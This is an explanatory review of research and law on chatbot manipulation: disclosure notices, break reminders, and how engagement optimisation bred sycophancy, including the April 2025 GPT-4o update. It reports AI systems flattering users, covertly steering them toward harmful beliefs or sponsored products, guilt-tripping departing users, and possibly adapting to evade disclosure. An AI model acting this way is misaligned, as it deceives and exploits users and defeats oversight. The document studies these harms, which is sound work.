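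These warnings reduce the influence of good arguments as well as bad ones. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told their chatbot to argue from evidence and avoid emotional appeals, but disclosing its purpose still halved its effect. A health service that openly used a chatbot to encourage vaccination might lose influence in the same way. Orchinik and Rand leave open whether a warning could make people more discerning instead of just more sceptical.

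Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation has to be covert. If so, the remaining 6.3 points probably don't count as manipulation, though they still could on Klenk's account.

### Telling people who pays

The evidence on sponsorship is less encouraging. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent readers to choose an e-book to keep. They randomly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so a random choice would be a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

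| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% |
| Chatbot that promoted sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot that promoted them and hid its intent | 40.7% |

The warning and labels together reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. Based on the published standard errors, the true reduction could be as large as about 12 points. Even a reduction that large would remove less than a third of the chatbot's influence, measured as the share of sponsored choices above the 20 per cent expected by chance.

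One possible reason a warning would work for politics but not for books is that people often have political opinions to defend, while someone looking for a novel may have no reason to prefer an unsponsored one. The researchers also chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse than the others on average, and following the recommendation wasn't necessarily a mistake. Someone buying vitamins would have more reason to care about sponsorship if a pharmacy next door sold the same tablets for less.

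But some participants objected once they knew more. Participants could swap their book for a dollar. After the researchers explained the experiment, the share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points in each of the three groups whose chatbot promoted sponsored books. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels, which suggests that the labels left out something they cared about.

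*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) concludes from a survey of 48 people that users will accept ads in chatbot answers only if companies clearly disclose them. But *LLMAdBench* (2026) points out that a label may make an ad inside an answer read less smoothly and feel intrusive. A shop therefore has a reason to make its labels easy to miss.

### Telling people which technique it is using

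Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested general warnings about one technique, sycophancy. They asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with a version of GPT-4o that always took their side. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong, some saw the same banner with an added sentence about harm to relationships and well-being, and some saw a banner that said only "This chatbot is AI, not human". None of the banners significantly changed how far people thought they were in the right or how willing they were to apologise and make amends.

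Smith and colleagues instead pointed out manipulation techniques as a chatbot used them. They had 488 Americans ask the chatbot for advice on topics such as managing money, while it secretly steered them towards a harmful belief. After its third reply, half of the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. Tags then marked each manipulative reply as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking a reply highlighted the relevant phrase, named the technique and explained the hidden aim it might serve.

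People who didn't see the notices moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief, while those who saw them moved 3.3 points, a reduction of 78 per cent. The notices revealed both the chatbot's intent and its techniques, and the researchers didn't test a general warning by itself, so it's unclear how much revealing the techniques added.

The system also had access to the chatbot's plans. The chatbot planned which technique to use before each reply, and the tags came from that plan. An outside monitor wouldn't have these plans, because a shop has little reason to publish them. When Smith and colleagues had a language model identify techniques from the text alone, it barely agreed with human labellers (kappas of 0.01 to 0.11), who agreed only moderately with each other.

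*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) used a detector that read only the conversation. An animated dog beside the chat barked when the detector found any of five dark patterns from DarkBench, including flattery and brand bias. The 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation with a chatbot that used ten scripted dark patterns. Participants without the dog followed the chatbot's loaded suggestions 71.7 per cent of the time, compared with 53.7 per cent for those who got a warning they could dismiss. Half of those without the dog chose an expensive hotel with poor ratings, compared with 13 per cent of those who got this warning.

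More demanding versions didn't work better. When people had to write a reply to each warning, they followed 63.0 per cent of the suggestions, and when they studied dark patterns beforehand, they followed about 60 per cent. None of these figures differed significantly from the result without the dog, but each group had only 30 people, too few to establish which version works best.

In the group that could dismiss the warnings, the dog also barked at an average of 4.1 of the 18 messages scripted as innocent and missed 1.3 of the 10 scripted as manipulative, so nearly a third of its barks were false alarms. People may have become warier of the chatbot in general without learning anything about particular techniques. Having the dog bark at random for another group would test this.

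Flattery may be unusually hard to counter with a notice. Across all groups in Poonsiriwong and colleagues' study, people followed 77.0 per cent of the suggestions that came with flattery, more than for any other dark pattern, and flagged only 4.0 per cent of those messages as suspicious. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophancy works partly by making people feel understood, and their banners didn't reduce that feeling.

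### Trust and choice can come apart

The next table sets the effects on trust and recognition beside the effects on belief and choice.

| Notice | Trust or recognition | Belief or choice |
|---|---|---|
| AI label (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | No meaningful change | No meaningful change |
| Intent and instructions (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Chatbot seemed colder and more manipulative | Influence fell by half |
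| General warning about persuasion (Orchinik and Rand) | No significant change in trust in AI | Influence fell by roughly a quarter to a half |
| "Sponsored" labels and warning (Salvi and colleagues) | Accuracy in spotting promoted books rose from 17.9% to 35.1% | No significant change |
| Sycophancy warning (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Slightly lower trust | No significant change |
| Live tags and hidden aims (Smith and colleagues) | Trust in its intentions fell from 5.0 to 3.5 out of 7 | Influence fell by 78% |
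| Barking dog, dismissible warning (Poonsiriwong and colleagues) | No significant change in flagging or awareness | Fewer people followed the chatbot |

Readers became better at spotting promoted books but still chose them. People with the barking dog resisted the chatbot without becoming better at spotting manipulation. A company that checked only whether people noticed or understood a warning could therefore reject an effective warning or keep an ineffective one.

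The gap in Ibrahim and colleagues' results is narrower than their title suggests. The longer banner reduced how objective people thought the chatbot was by 0.11 standard deviations, which was significant, and their belief that they were in the right by a similar 0.09, which wasn't. The intervals allow for a reduction of up to 0.2 in that belief, so the banner may have had a small effect on it. The evidence for a gap is stronger for willingness to make amends, where the estimate for the longer banner was almost exactly zero.

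In Smith and colleagues' trial, the warning notices reduced people's intention to act on the chatbot's advice, but by less than they lowered people's opinion of its ethics and motives. People often cooperated even after the notices began. About 40 per cent of all messages from people who received the notices showed no resistance, and fewer than 5 per cent challenged the chatbot's motives. People disputed its claims or asked for something more specific much more often.

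### Chatbots that adapt to the notice

These trials can't fully test the danger that Cain, Loewenstein and Moore identified, because it depends on an adviser who knows about the disclosure and reacts to it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr kept the chatbot from learning which notice people had seen. This made the comparison fair, but a shop required to display a notice will know about it and may train its chatbot on conversations with customers who have read it.

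Disclosure could cause harmful displacement if that chatbot is still rewarded for sales. It might learn to exaggerate more, as the human advisers did, or to use the notice to gain trust by saying, "Yes, the shop wants me to sell these, so do check what I tell you." Few customers would check, and the candour might make them less suspicious of a selective list of facts.

When Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot to hide its intent, people chose sponsored books less often, but still nearly twice as often as with the search page. Their accuracy in identifying the promoted books fell to 9.5 per cent. A seller who feared complaints might accept fewer sales in return for influence that few customers notice.

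Researchers could look for such displacement with the same comparison as for a penalty, training one chatbot on simulated customers who see an intent notice and another on simulated customers who don't. They would also need to check that the notice is accurate. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a company can misstate its chatbot's purpose, and argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

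### Reminders for lonely users

In February 2026, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that reminding people a chatbot isn't human could do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises the argument. People who seek out a chatbot for company already know it isn't human, so a reminder may not reduce their risk. If they turned to it because they were lonely, being reminded that they aren't talking to a person could make their distress worse.

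Campos-Castillo also mentions a young person who died by suicide and whose final message said they wished to join the chatbot in its reality (UW-Milwaukee, *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*). A single case can't show that reminders cause such wishes. The paper is an opinion piece, not a trial, and the two researchers don't reject reminders altogether. They think the effect probably depends on the subject of the conversation, and they call for research on the timing of reminders. They also want studies of the wording and of how reminders affect emotional dependence (Michigan State University, 2026).

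The New York legislator Alex Bores had made the opposite case in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025), arguing that people start to treat a chatbot as human even when they know it is an AI, and that a reminder interrupts the growing attachment. His argument answers the objection that users already know they are talking to an AI, since people can know something without keeping it in mind. It doesn't answer the worry about distress, because interrupting the attachment may itself be distressing.

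Both sides assume that reminders affect how people feel about the chatbot. A 2024 paper by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, which Ibrahim and colleagues cite, gives some support for this. It found that AI can help people feel heard, but that an AI label weakens the effect. Bores would see that as a benefit, though it could be a loss for a lonely user. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, however, the "not human" banner had no detectable effect on whether people felt understood and cared for. Those conversations lasted only eight exchanges, so the result may not hold for long relationships.

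### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is already obvious. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested this kind of identity notice, using the European Commission's badge, and found that it had no meaningful effect on persuasion. Nearly all participants who saw no label still recognised the chatbot as an AI, so many companies might argue that they fall under the exception.

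Article 50 doesn't require a chatbot to disclose that it intends to persuade. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest building on the EU's separate rules for political advertising. Those rules don't cover chatbots, but they require advertisers to identify political ads, name the sponsor and explain how they used personal data to target people.

New York's Article 47, in force since 5 November 2025, applies to AI companions. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), operators must tell users that they are not communicating with a human at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if it continues. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. The notice requirement doesn't restrict which techniques the chatbot can use,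 whereas the later Article 48 bans some techniques for minors.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested almost the same wording in a permanent banner and found no detectable effect on any of their measures. But none of the trials repeated a notice every three hours or followed people who regularly use companion apps, so they can't show whether New York's reminders interrupt attachment, as Bores hopes, or upset lonely users. The repeated notice might also help as a reminder to take a break, whatever it says. However, someone who talks to a companion for two hours every evening would see only the opening notice.

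Defenders of disclosure laws can argue that people have a right to know what they are talking to, even if knowing doesn't make them harder to persuade. Gallegos and colleagues accept that labels can serve other purposes, such as helping people decide what to read. A customer who learns that she is talking to software may withhold her medical history or ask for a human pharmacist, so the notice can be useful even if it doesn't change which vitamins she buys.

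This is a good argument for the notice at the start, but a weaker one for repeated reminders. If a user still remembers that the companion is an AI, telling him again does nothing more to respect his rights, so the case for reminders depends on whether they help him. The argument also supports more disclosure than either law requires. Most people can guess that a shop's chatbot is an AI, but they may not know that it has instructions to sell the premium bottle, or that the manufacturer pays for the recommendation.

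## Friction through break reminders, cooling-off periods and usage limits

Friction such as a reminder can help even if it contains no new information, as long as it makes people pause. Sessions with a companion app can run for hours because each reply prompts another, and a break reminder is meant to give users a chance to decide whether to continue. People who have started to buy or confess something tend to carry on. A customer who orders vitamins just after hearing about broken hips might feel differently the next morning, so the shop could hold her order overnight. People also accept an AI system's advice because they see it before they have thought about the question, so an interface could prompt them for their own answer first.

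The timing of each measure has to fit the problem. A break reminder after two hours can't help the vitamin buyer if her whole conversation lasts ten minutes, and an overnight hold on orders doesn't help someone who talks to an AI companion until three in the morning.

### One tap at OpenAI, a ban at Character.AI

OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT on 4 August 2025. In the example in OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company uses a pop-up to tell the user that they have been chatting for a while and ask whether this is a good time for a break. The two buttons are "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". According to Engadget's *ChatGPT will now remind you to take breaks, following mental health concerns*, users have to click or tap through the pop-up to continue, so the friction is one tap. OpenAI didn't specify how long a session has to be before a reminder appears,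 and said it would keep adjusting when and how reminders appear. It later listed the reminders among its measures for people in distress.

Session timers may track the wrong variable. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a self-report study of young adults, suggests that how often people turn to a chatbot, and how their use changes over time, may indicate dependence better than session length does. OpenAI says it doesn't measure success by time spent, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. But it does pay attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it treats as a sign of usefulness. If the study is right, frequent return could also be a sign of dependence.

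Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, went much further. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November (Fortune, 2025). Until then, it would limit their chats to two hours a day and gradually lower that limit. Sofi (2026), in *What China's Emotional AI Rules Get Right About Chatbot Design*, describes this as a complete ban on minors, but the company planned to let teenagers keep making videos and stories with the characters. The limits also depend on knowing who is a minor, and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how the company would verify ages. Sofi's stronger criticism is that Character.AI left its engagement optimisation in place for adults, who can be just as vulnerable.

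### The clause that California dropped

California's *CA SB243*, signed in October 2025, also ties reminders to elapsed time. If a company knows that a user of its companion chatbot is a minor, it must by default remind them, at least every three hours during a continuing interaction, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. The law doesn't require break reminders for adults or for minors whose age the company doesn't know.

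According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, earlier versions of the bill would also have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions, and from encouraging more engagement, usage or responses. An analysis for the California Legislature calls such rewards a "variable reinforcement schedule". Slot machines use one because people keep trying for longer when they can't predict which attempt will pay. A companion app could do the same by sending affectionate messages only now and then.

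The reward clause was still in the bill when the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed it. California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025), on the version of 3 July, describes a duty to prevent "engagement-maximizing strategies" that manipulate users emotionally. A later analysis for the California Legislature opens instead with the duty to disclose that the chatbot is an AI. By then legislators had also narrowed the three-hour notice from all users to known minors, and added the suggestion of a break. The reward clause did not become law. Trade groups including TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association had opposed the bill, but that doesn't establish why legislators removed the clause.

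Its wording had problems. A language model's answers vary in quality, so users who occasionally get a wonderful one receive rewards at unpredictable intervals, whether or not the company intended it. "Encouraging increased usage" could also cover making the chatbot more useful. Legislators could have written a narrower rule, for example against timing affectionate messages at random to bring people back, but they dropped the limit on a mechanism and kept the part that can be enforced with a clock.

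### China's two-hour reminder, before and after revision

China published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025, and the final version took effect on 15 July 2026. The table compares the draft with the final *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services* (2026).

| Subject | Draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Long sessions | After two hours of continuous use, remind the user to pause, by pop-up or similar means | Every two hours of continuous use, remind the user to watch the time, in the conversation or by pop-up |
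| Leaving | Companionship services must stop when asked | All covered services must stop when asked, and may not prolong the interaction to prevent it |
| Minors | Emotional companionship with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives; a guardian's consent for other covered services under 14 |
| Suicide or self-harm | A person takes over the conversation | The provider steps in with help and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
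| Manipulation | No inducing unreasonable decisions through algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or "emotional traps" | No inducing unreasonable decisions through psychological manipulation that harms users' lawful rights and interests |

Regulators kept the two-hour interval in the final rule but softened the message. The draft required a prompt to take a break, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reported, while the final rule requires only a reminder about time. Just Security still describes the final rule as requiring a prompt to take a break, though it correctly notes that the rule applies at any age. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists the reminder among the duties towards users who show signs of dependence, but in the full text it is a separate duty that covers all users.

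Letting the chatbot deliver the reminder in conversation may matter more than the softer wording, because the reminder then comes from the character the user is attached to instead of from a pop-up in the interface. For example, "Two hours already! Time flies when I'm with you" mentions the time but also gives the user a reason to stay.

The final rules go beyond timers. They also forbid companies from making dependence a goal of the service, or from flattering users so excessively that they become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) quotes a law school dean, Chen Liang, who expects this to move companies away from maximising engagement. The fines alone seem unlikely to do that, since they stop at 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) for serious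 or uncorrected violations and 200,000 yuan for those that harm someone's life or health. The power to order a company to stop offering the service is a bigger threat.

The vitamin shop would probably escape all of this, since the rules exclude customer-service chatbots that don't offer continuing emotional interaction.

Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, pointed out in February that nobody had tested either China's approach or California's at scale. China's two-hour threshold and California's three-hour threshold therefore look more like guesses than research findings.

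### Trials with chatbots

Researchers have hardly tested friction in chatbots, and the nearest trials concern writing with AI rather than manipulation or long sessions. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, gave 24 people short writing tasks with an ordinary chatbot and with six versions that put an obstacle into every exchange:

- Users had to write a prompt of at least 20 words, and the reply was at most about half as long as the prompt.
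- Users had to draft their own answer before the chatbot replied.
- The reply stayed blurred unless users held down four keys at once.
- The reply disappeared after 15 seconds, until users unlocked it again.
- The chatbot replied with one sentence at a time.
- The chatbot replied only with questions.

All six made the task slower and more demanding, and made people feel that the text was more their own. The effects on memory were less consistent. Extra effort helped when people spent it working out an answer, but got in the way when they spent it satisfying the interface. Chen and Gero also considered hiding replies for a long waiting period, but dropped the idea because it seemed excessive for a short exchange and might feel like a punishment.

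The second design is the most promising against manipulation, because a customer who has already written down what she wants from a supplement can compare the sales pitch with it. But none of the chatbots in the study had a hidden goal, so the study can't show whether writing a first draft would protect users from a chatbot that did.

Trials of break reminders could copy a control condition from *Who Thinks First?* (2026). One version of the paper's writing tool releases AI assistance gradually as people engage with the task. The control version imposes a similar delay but unlocks the AI whatever they do. A difference in results between the two would show that engagement matters beyond the wait. *Who Thinks First?* also cites a 2026 experiment by Qin and colleagues, in which early access to a language model helped people's critical thinking when they were short of time but could impair it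 when they had enough. A delay may therefore hurt people who are in a hurry, even if it helps others.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested whether friction makes people less likely to accept bad advice from an AI. In a single session, 199 people tried to make meals healthier by replacing an ingredient, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before seeing its suggestion, some had to request it, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it. These groups accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. However, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that protected them best, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. A company that tunes its product on user approval would probably remove this kind of friction.

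### Indirect evidence from apps, games and gambling

The best available evidence on long sessions is indirect because it comes from products other than chatbots. Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023), in *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*, studied an app that makes people pause when they open a distracting app and offers to close it. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, let people set daily limits on their own social media use. In 2024, NPR and Kentucky Public Radio reported on internal TikTok documents from a lawsuit, including a test of the prompt teenagers see after an hour on the app. Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths (2014) examined a pop-up shown on a gambling site after 1,000 slot games in a row. Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) studied China's 2019 rule limiting minors to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days.

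| Friction | People or data | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause before opening an app (Grüning and colleagues) | 280 users of one sec | Six weeks | People backed out 36% of the time, and attempts to open the apps fell by 37% |
| Self-set limits (Allcott and colleagues) | About 2,000 Android users | 12 weeks | Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16% |
| One-hour prompt (TikTok) | Teenagers | Not reported | Use fell from about 108.5 to 107 minutes a day |
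| Gambling pop-up (Auer and colleagues) | Several thousand long sessions before and after its introduction | One message per long session | Nine times as many sessions ended at that point, but still only about 1% |
| Legal limit on gaming (Zendle and colleagues) | 2.4 billion player profiles | Months before and after the rule | No credible evidence of less heavy play |

The large effects come from people who wanted to cut down. Everyone in the one sec study had chosen to install the app, and there was no control group, so their own determination may explain some of the decline. Allcott and colleagues randomly assigned people to groups, which makes their 16 per cent reduction more trustworthy, but their participants set the limits themselves. Teenagers on TikTok, most of whom hadn't asked for a prompt, reduced their use by 1.4 per cent. These studies differ in many other ways, so the pattern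 is suggestive at most. If it holds for chatbots, break reminders will mainly help people who already partly want to stop, and will help the most attached users least.

Zendle and colleagues' data came from games that use one company's software and didn't identify players' ages, so adults' play could have masked a fall among minors. China also tightened its limits in 2021, after the period they studied. Their finding shows that announcing a hard limit doesn't guarantee that it will work, but hard limits could still be effective.

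### Reminders, delays and hard limits

A second experiment in the one sec study compared the effects of the intervention's parts. The option to back out of opening the app had a stronger effect than either the wait or a message inviting people to reflect. This suggests an easy improvement to OpenAI's pop-up, in which neither button is labelled as ending the session. A button that closed the chat and saved the user's place would make stopping as easy as continuing.

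Enforced delays apply whether or not people opt in, but most cooling-off laws for purchases let the sale go through and give the customer time to cancel. The US Federal Trade Commission allows three business days for many door-to-door sales, but not for purchases made entirely online. EU law allows 14 days for most online purchases. In *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, Sovern (2014) surveyed businesses required to offer this right and found that few customers use it. Perhaps most were happy with what they bought, but cancelling also takes effort, and customers may already have the product by then.

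A delay before a sale makes not buying the default, because the sale goes through only if the customer returns. The clearest evidence for the effect of such a delay comes from handgun sales. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun waiting periods reduce gun deaths*, compared US states as they changed their laws from 1970 onwards, and estimated that making buyers wait reduces gun homicides by roughly 17 per cent. That figure doesn't carry over to products such as vitamins, because rage presumably fades faster than interest in a purchase. But the study shows that an enforced wait can prevent serious harm without anyone working out what provoked the buyer.

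Cooling-off periods work better against pressure than against deception. The vitamin buyer's fear and urgency may wear off overnight, but a false belief may not. If she still thinks that people with her blood test results end up with broken hips, she will confirm the order in the morning, and the delay will have made the decision feel more considered than it was. The delay can still help against deception if she uses it to check what the chatbot told her.

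Delays can also prevent disclosures that people would regret. In *A Field Trial of Privacy Nudges for Facebook*, Wang, Leon and colleagues (2014) tested a short delay before publishing posts in a six-week trial with 28 users. Some found it useful and others annoying. The same delay would be more intrusive on a chatbot because people send far more messages than posts. It might make sense only for messages that appear to contain health details or passwords.

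Hard limits leave the least to the user's judgement, which is a reason to reserve them for children or for adults who set their own. They can also increase the desire to continue. Blaszczynski and colleagues (2016) had 141 students play simulated blackjack and made some take a three- or eight-minute break. Students who took the eight-minute break craved further play more than those who had no break. A break spent watching a countdown may keep the user's mind on the chatbot.

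### Habit, other apps and people in distress

People who see the same pop-up every evening can learn to dismiss it unread. The one sec results are mildly encouraging because users still tried to open apps less often after six weeks, but they could remove one sec whenever it annoyed them. Nobody has published a comparable figure for ChatGPT's reminders. OpenAI could provide one by withholding the reminder from a random group and reporting how much both groups used ChatGPT in the first and twentieth weeks.

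A limit in one app also doesn't stop people from opening another. If each service runs its own two-hour reminder, someone could spend 90 minutes with each of four companions and never see one. A teenager shut out of Character.AI might move to a general-purpose chatbot or to a competitor that doesn't check ages. If a trial measures time only in the restricted app, this switch would look like a success, so researchers need to track total use across a person's devices, with consent. Phone-level limits avoid part of the problem, but a parent or user has to set them up.

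Interruptions probably do the most harm to people in distress. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that signs of emotional dependence correlate with high usage, so long-session reminders will reach many of the people who worry regulators most. They may also reach someone in the middle of describing suicidal thoughts, and nobody has measured how such a person reacts to a break reminder. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) provides indirect evidence from online posts, in which users whose chatbots had changed after an update described loss, emotional harm and being "pushed away". Changing a companion's personality is much more disruptive than showing a break reminder, but a daily limit that cuts off a conversation could feel similar to such a change. Character.AI's plan to lower its limit in stages was therefore sensible, though the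 stages had to fit into less than a month.

Interruptions by people carry a risk too. China's draft rules would have required a human to take over when a user explicitly raised suicide or self-harm. According to Singer and Sheehan, the legal scholar Jeremy Daum warned that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make things worse. The final rules instead require the company to provide help and notify a guardian or emergency contact, which some users may find just as alarming.

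A developer could postpone break reminders whenever a conversation looks like a crisis, but the system would then have to analyse the conversation. Sofi considers it an advantage that the two-hour reminder depends only on timing and needs no such analysis. A system that can recognise distress well enough to delay a reminder could also detect that the chatbot is exploiting that distress.

### Exposure and content

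Timers reduce manipulation only by reducing exposure. Suppose a companion chatbot sends 40 messages an hour and 5 per cent of them are manipulative. In a three-hour session, the user receives six manipulative messages. If a reminder persuades her to leave after two and a half hours, she receives five, but the chatbot still manipulates at the same rate. If a training penalty halves that rate and she stays for the full three hours, she receives three. With both measures, she receives an average of two and a half.

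This arithmetic assumes that manipulation is spread evenly through the conversation. If it builds up towards the end, as some of it did in CogManip's short simulations, cutting off the last part of a session removes a disproportionate share of the manipulation. But companion apps also use manipulative messages to keep people from leaving, and a reminder that prompts a user to say goodbye gives such an app another opportunity to guilt-trip them. China sensibly pairs its timer with a ban on obstructing exit. Neither OpenAI's pop-up nor California's three-hour reminder prevents an app from doing so.

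Short conversations end before a timed reminder appears. Conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments typically lasted 14 minutes. A chatbot could change someone's views in eight conversations of that length before the first Chinese reminder, and in twelve before the Californian one.

An overnight delay can weaken any trick whose effect fades, whether it is a guilt trip, a fake deadline or something no researcher has described, because friction doesn't depend on a list of techniques. A company can still adapt if it keeps rewarding its chatbot for sales or time spent. A companion app with a two-hour limit could learn to bring users back more often by ending each session with a cliffhanger. If the vitamin shop had to hold every order overnight, its chatbot might tell customers to order now because the waiting period has to start before the price doubles at midnight.

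## Deployed systems and manipulation that arises from engagement optimisation

Nobody at a companion app has to write the cliffhangers that bring users back. The company can arrive at them through engagement optimisation alone, in four steps:

1. It picks a metric, such as how often users reply, press thumbs up or return the next day.
2. The model's replies vary. When a user says goodbye, it usually says goodbye too, but now and then it adds that there is something it has been meaning to tell them.
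3. A program keeps the replies that do best on the metric.
4. The company trains the next version of the model on those replies, and the cycle starts again.

Suppose that 5 per cent of the model's goodbyes contain a hook of this kind, and that the program picks the best of four candidate replies each time. If it always ranks replies with a hook highest, users will see a hook whenever any of the four candidates has one. This happens 1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5 per cent of the time. If the company trains the model to write like the chosen replies and repeats the process, the share rises to 56 per cent in the second round and 96 per cent in the third. In general, picking from N candidates in this way turns a share p into 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

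A slight preference has the same effect more slowly. If the program is 10 per cent more likely to keep a reply with a hook than one without, the odds of a hook grow by 10 per cent each round, and the share of replies with a hook rises from 5 per cent to 86 per cent after 50 rounds.

These numbers are invented, but they show how the result can arise without anyone intending it. The program only needs to predict which reply will get an answer, and it can do that without recognising a hook. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy describes the same problem with approval, where a model learns to exploit quirks in the people who rate it instead of improving its answers. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' ratings did this within a few rounds.

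### Why a list of techniques can miss it

If the company bans guilt trips and false deadlines, the program will still choose among the remaining replies, such as "Before you go, I want to say one more thing." That reply contains no guilt, threat or deadline. It matches none of the eight cues that Akbulut and colleagues counted, unless the chatbot has nothing more to say, in which case it is a false promise.

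Flattery is harder still, because there may be no single reply at fault. Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot whether they were right to walk out of a family dinner, and 40 of them were. If the chatbot tells 90 of them they were right, it has misled at least 50. But a reviewer who reads any one conversation will find a kind and plausible reply to one side of the story. To detect the problem, the reviewer would need to know how often the chatbot agreed across all the conversations and roughly how often it should have.

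### Chai's experiments with retention

Chai Research, which runs a companion app, carried out the first three steps openly. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) started with a language model tuned on novels, because tuning on ordinary dialogue had made it bland. They then trained a second, smaller model on millions of users' conversations to predict how engaging a reply would be. For each message, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies and the app showed the one that the second model scored highest.

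In a 30-day test on new users, they compared three definitions of a good reply with no selection at all.

| What the scoring model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The definition of engagement that lengthened conversations most did the least to bring users back a month later. Conversation length and user retention are therefore different targets, and a company's choice between them probably affects what kind of chatbot it gets.

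Irvine and colleagues measured how long people talked and whether they returned, not what the winning replies said. They assumed that people talk longer to a chatbot they find captivating, which is reasonable for an entertainment product. But the gain could have come from better stories, clinginess or both. They also planned to take the fourth step later by alternately training the chatbot and the scoring model on the latest conversations.

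### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of selection for approval is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gave more detail. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and in line with the Model Spec. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together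 they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small shift in weights can be enough to do this. Suppose a user asks whether to resign in the middle of an argument with a manager. An honest reply scores 0.70 for quality and pleases 60 per cent of users, while a flattering one scores 0.65 and pleases 80 per cent. If approval makes up a tenth of the reward and quality the rest, the honest reply scores higher, by 0.690 to 0.665. If approval makes up three-tenths, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.695 to 0.670. The order switches at one-fifth, so a developer could increase the weight on approval gradually, see no harm, and then find that another small increase changes the chatbot's behaviour. Xu describes this kind of sudden jump. OpenAI didn't publish its weights, so nobody outside the company can tell how close it had been to such a point.

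The update went through OpenAI's usual checks.

| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the model was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | OpenAI had none in its release process |

OpenAI released the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. User approval had been both a reward during training and the main evidence for release. A trial that measures whether users like a model can't reveal that training has made it sycophantic. A similar problem arose with Wei and colleagues' prosecutors, because the same model penalised their techniques and then counted them.

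A written rule didn't prevent the failure either. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but no test stood between that clause and the release.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as expected. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to:

- treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good;
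- add tests for sycophancy to the release process;
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early;
- revise how it uses feedback, with heavy weight on long-term satisfaction;
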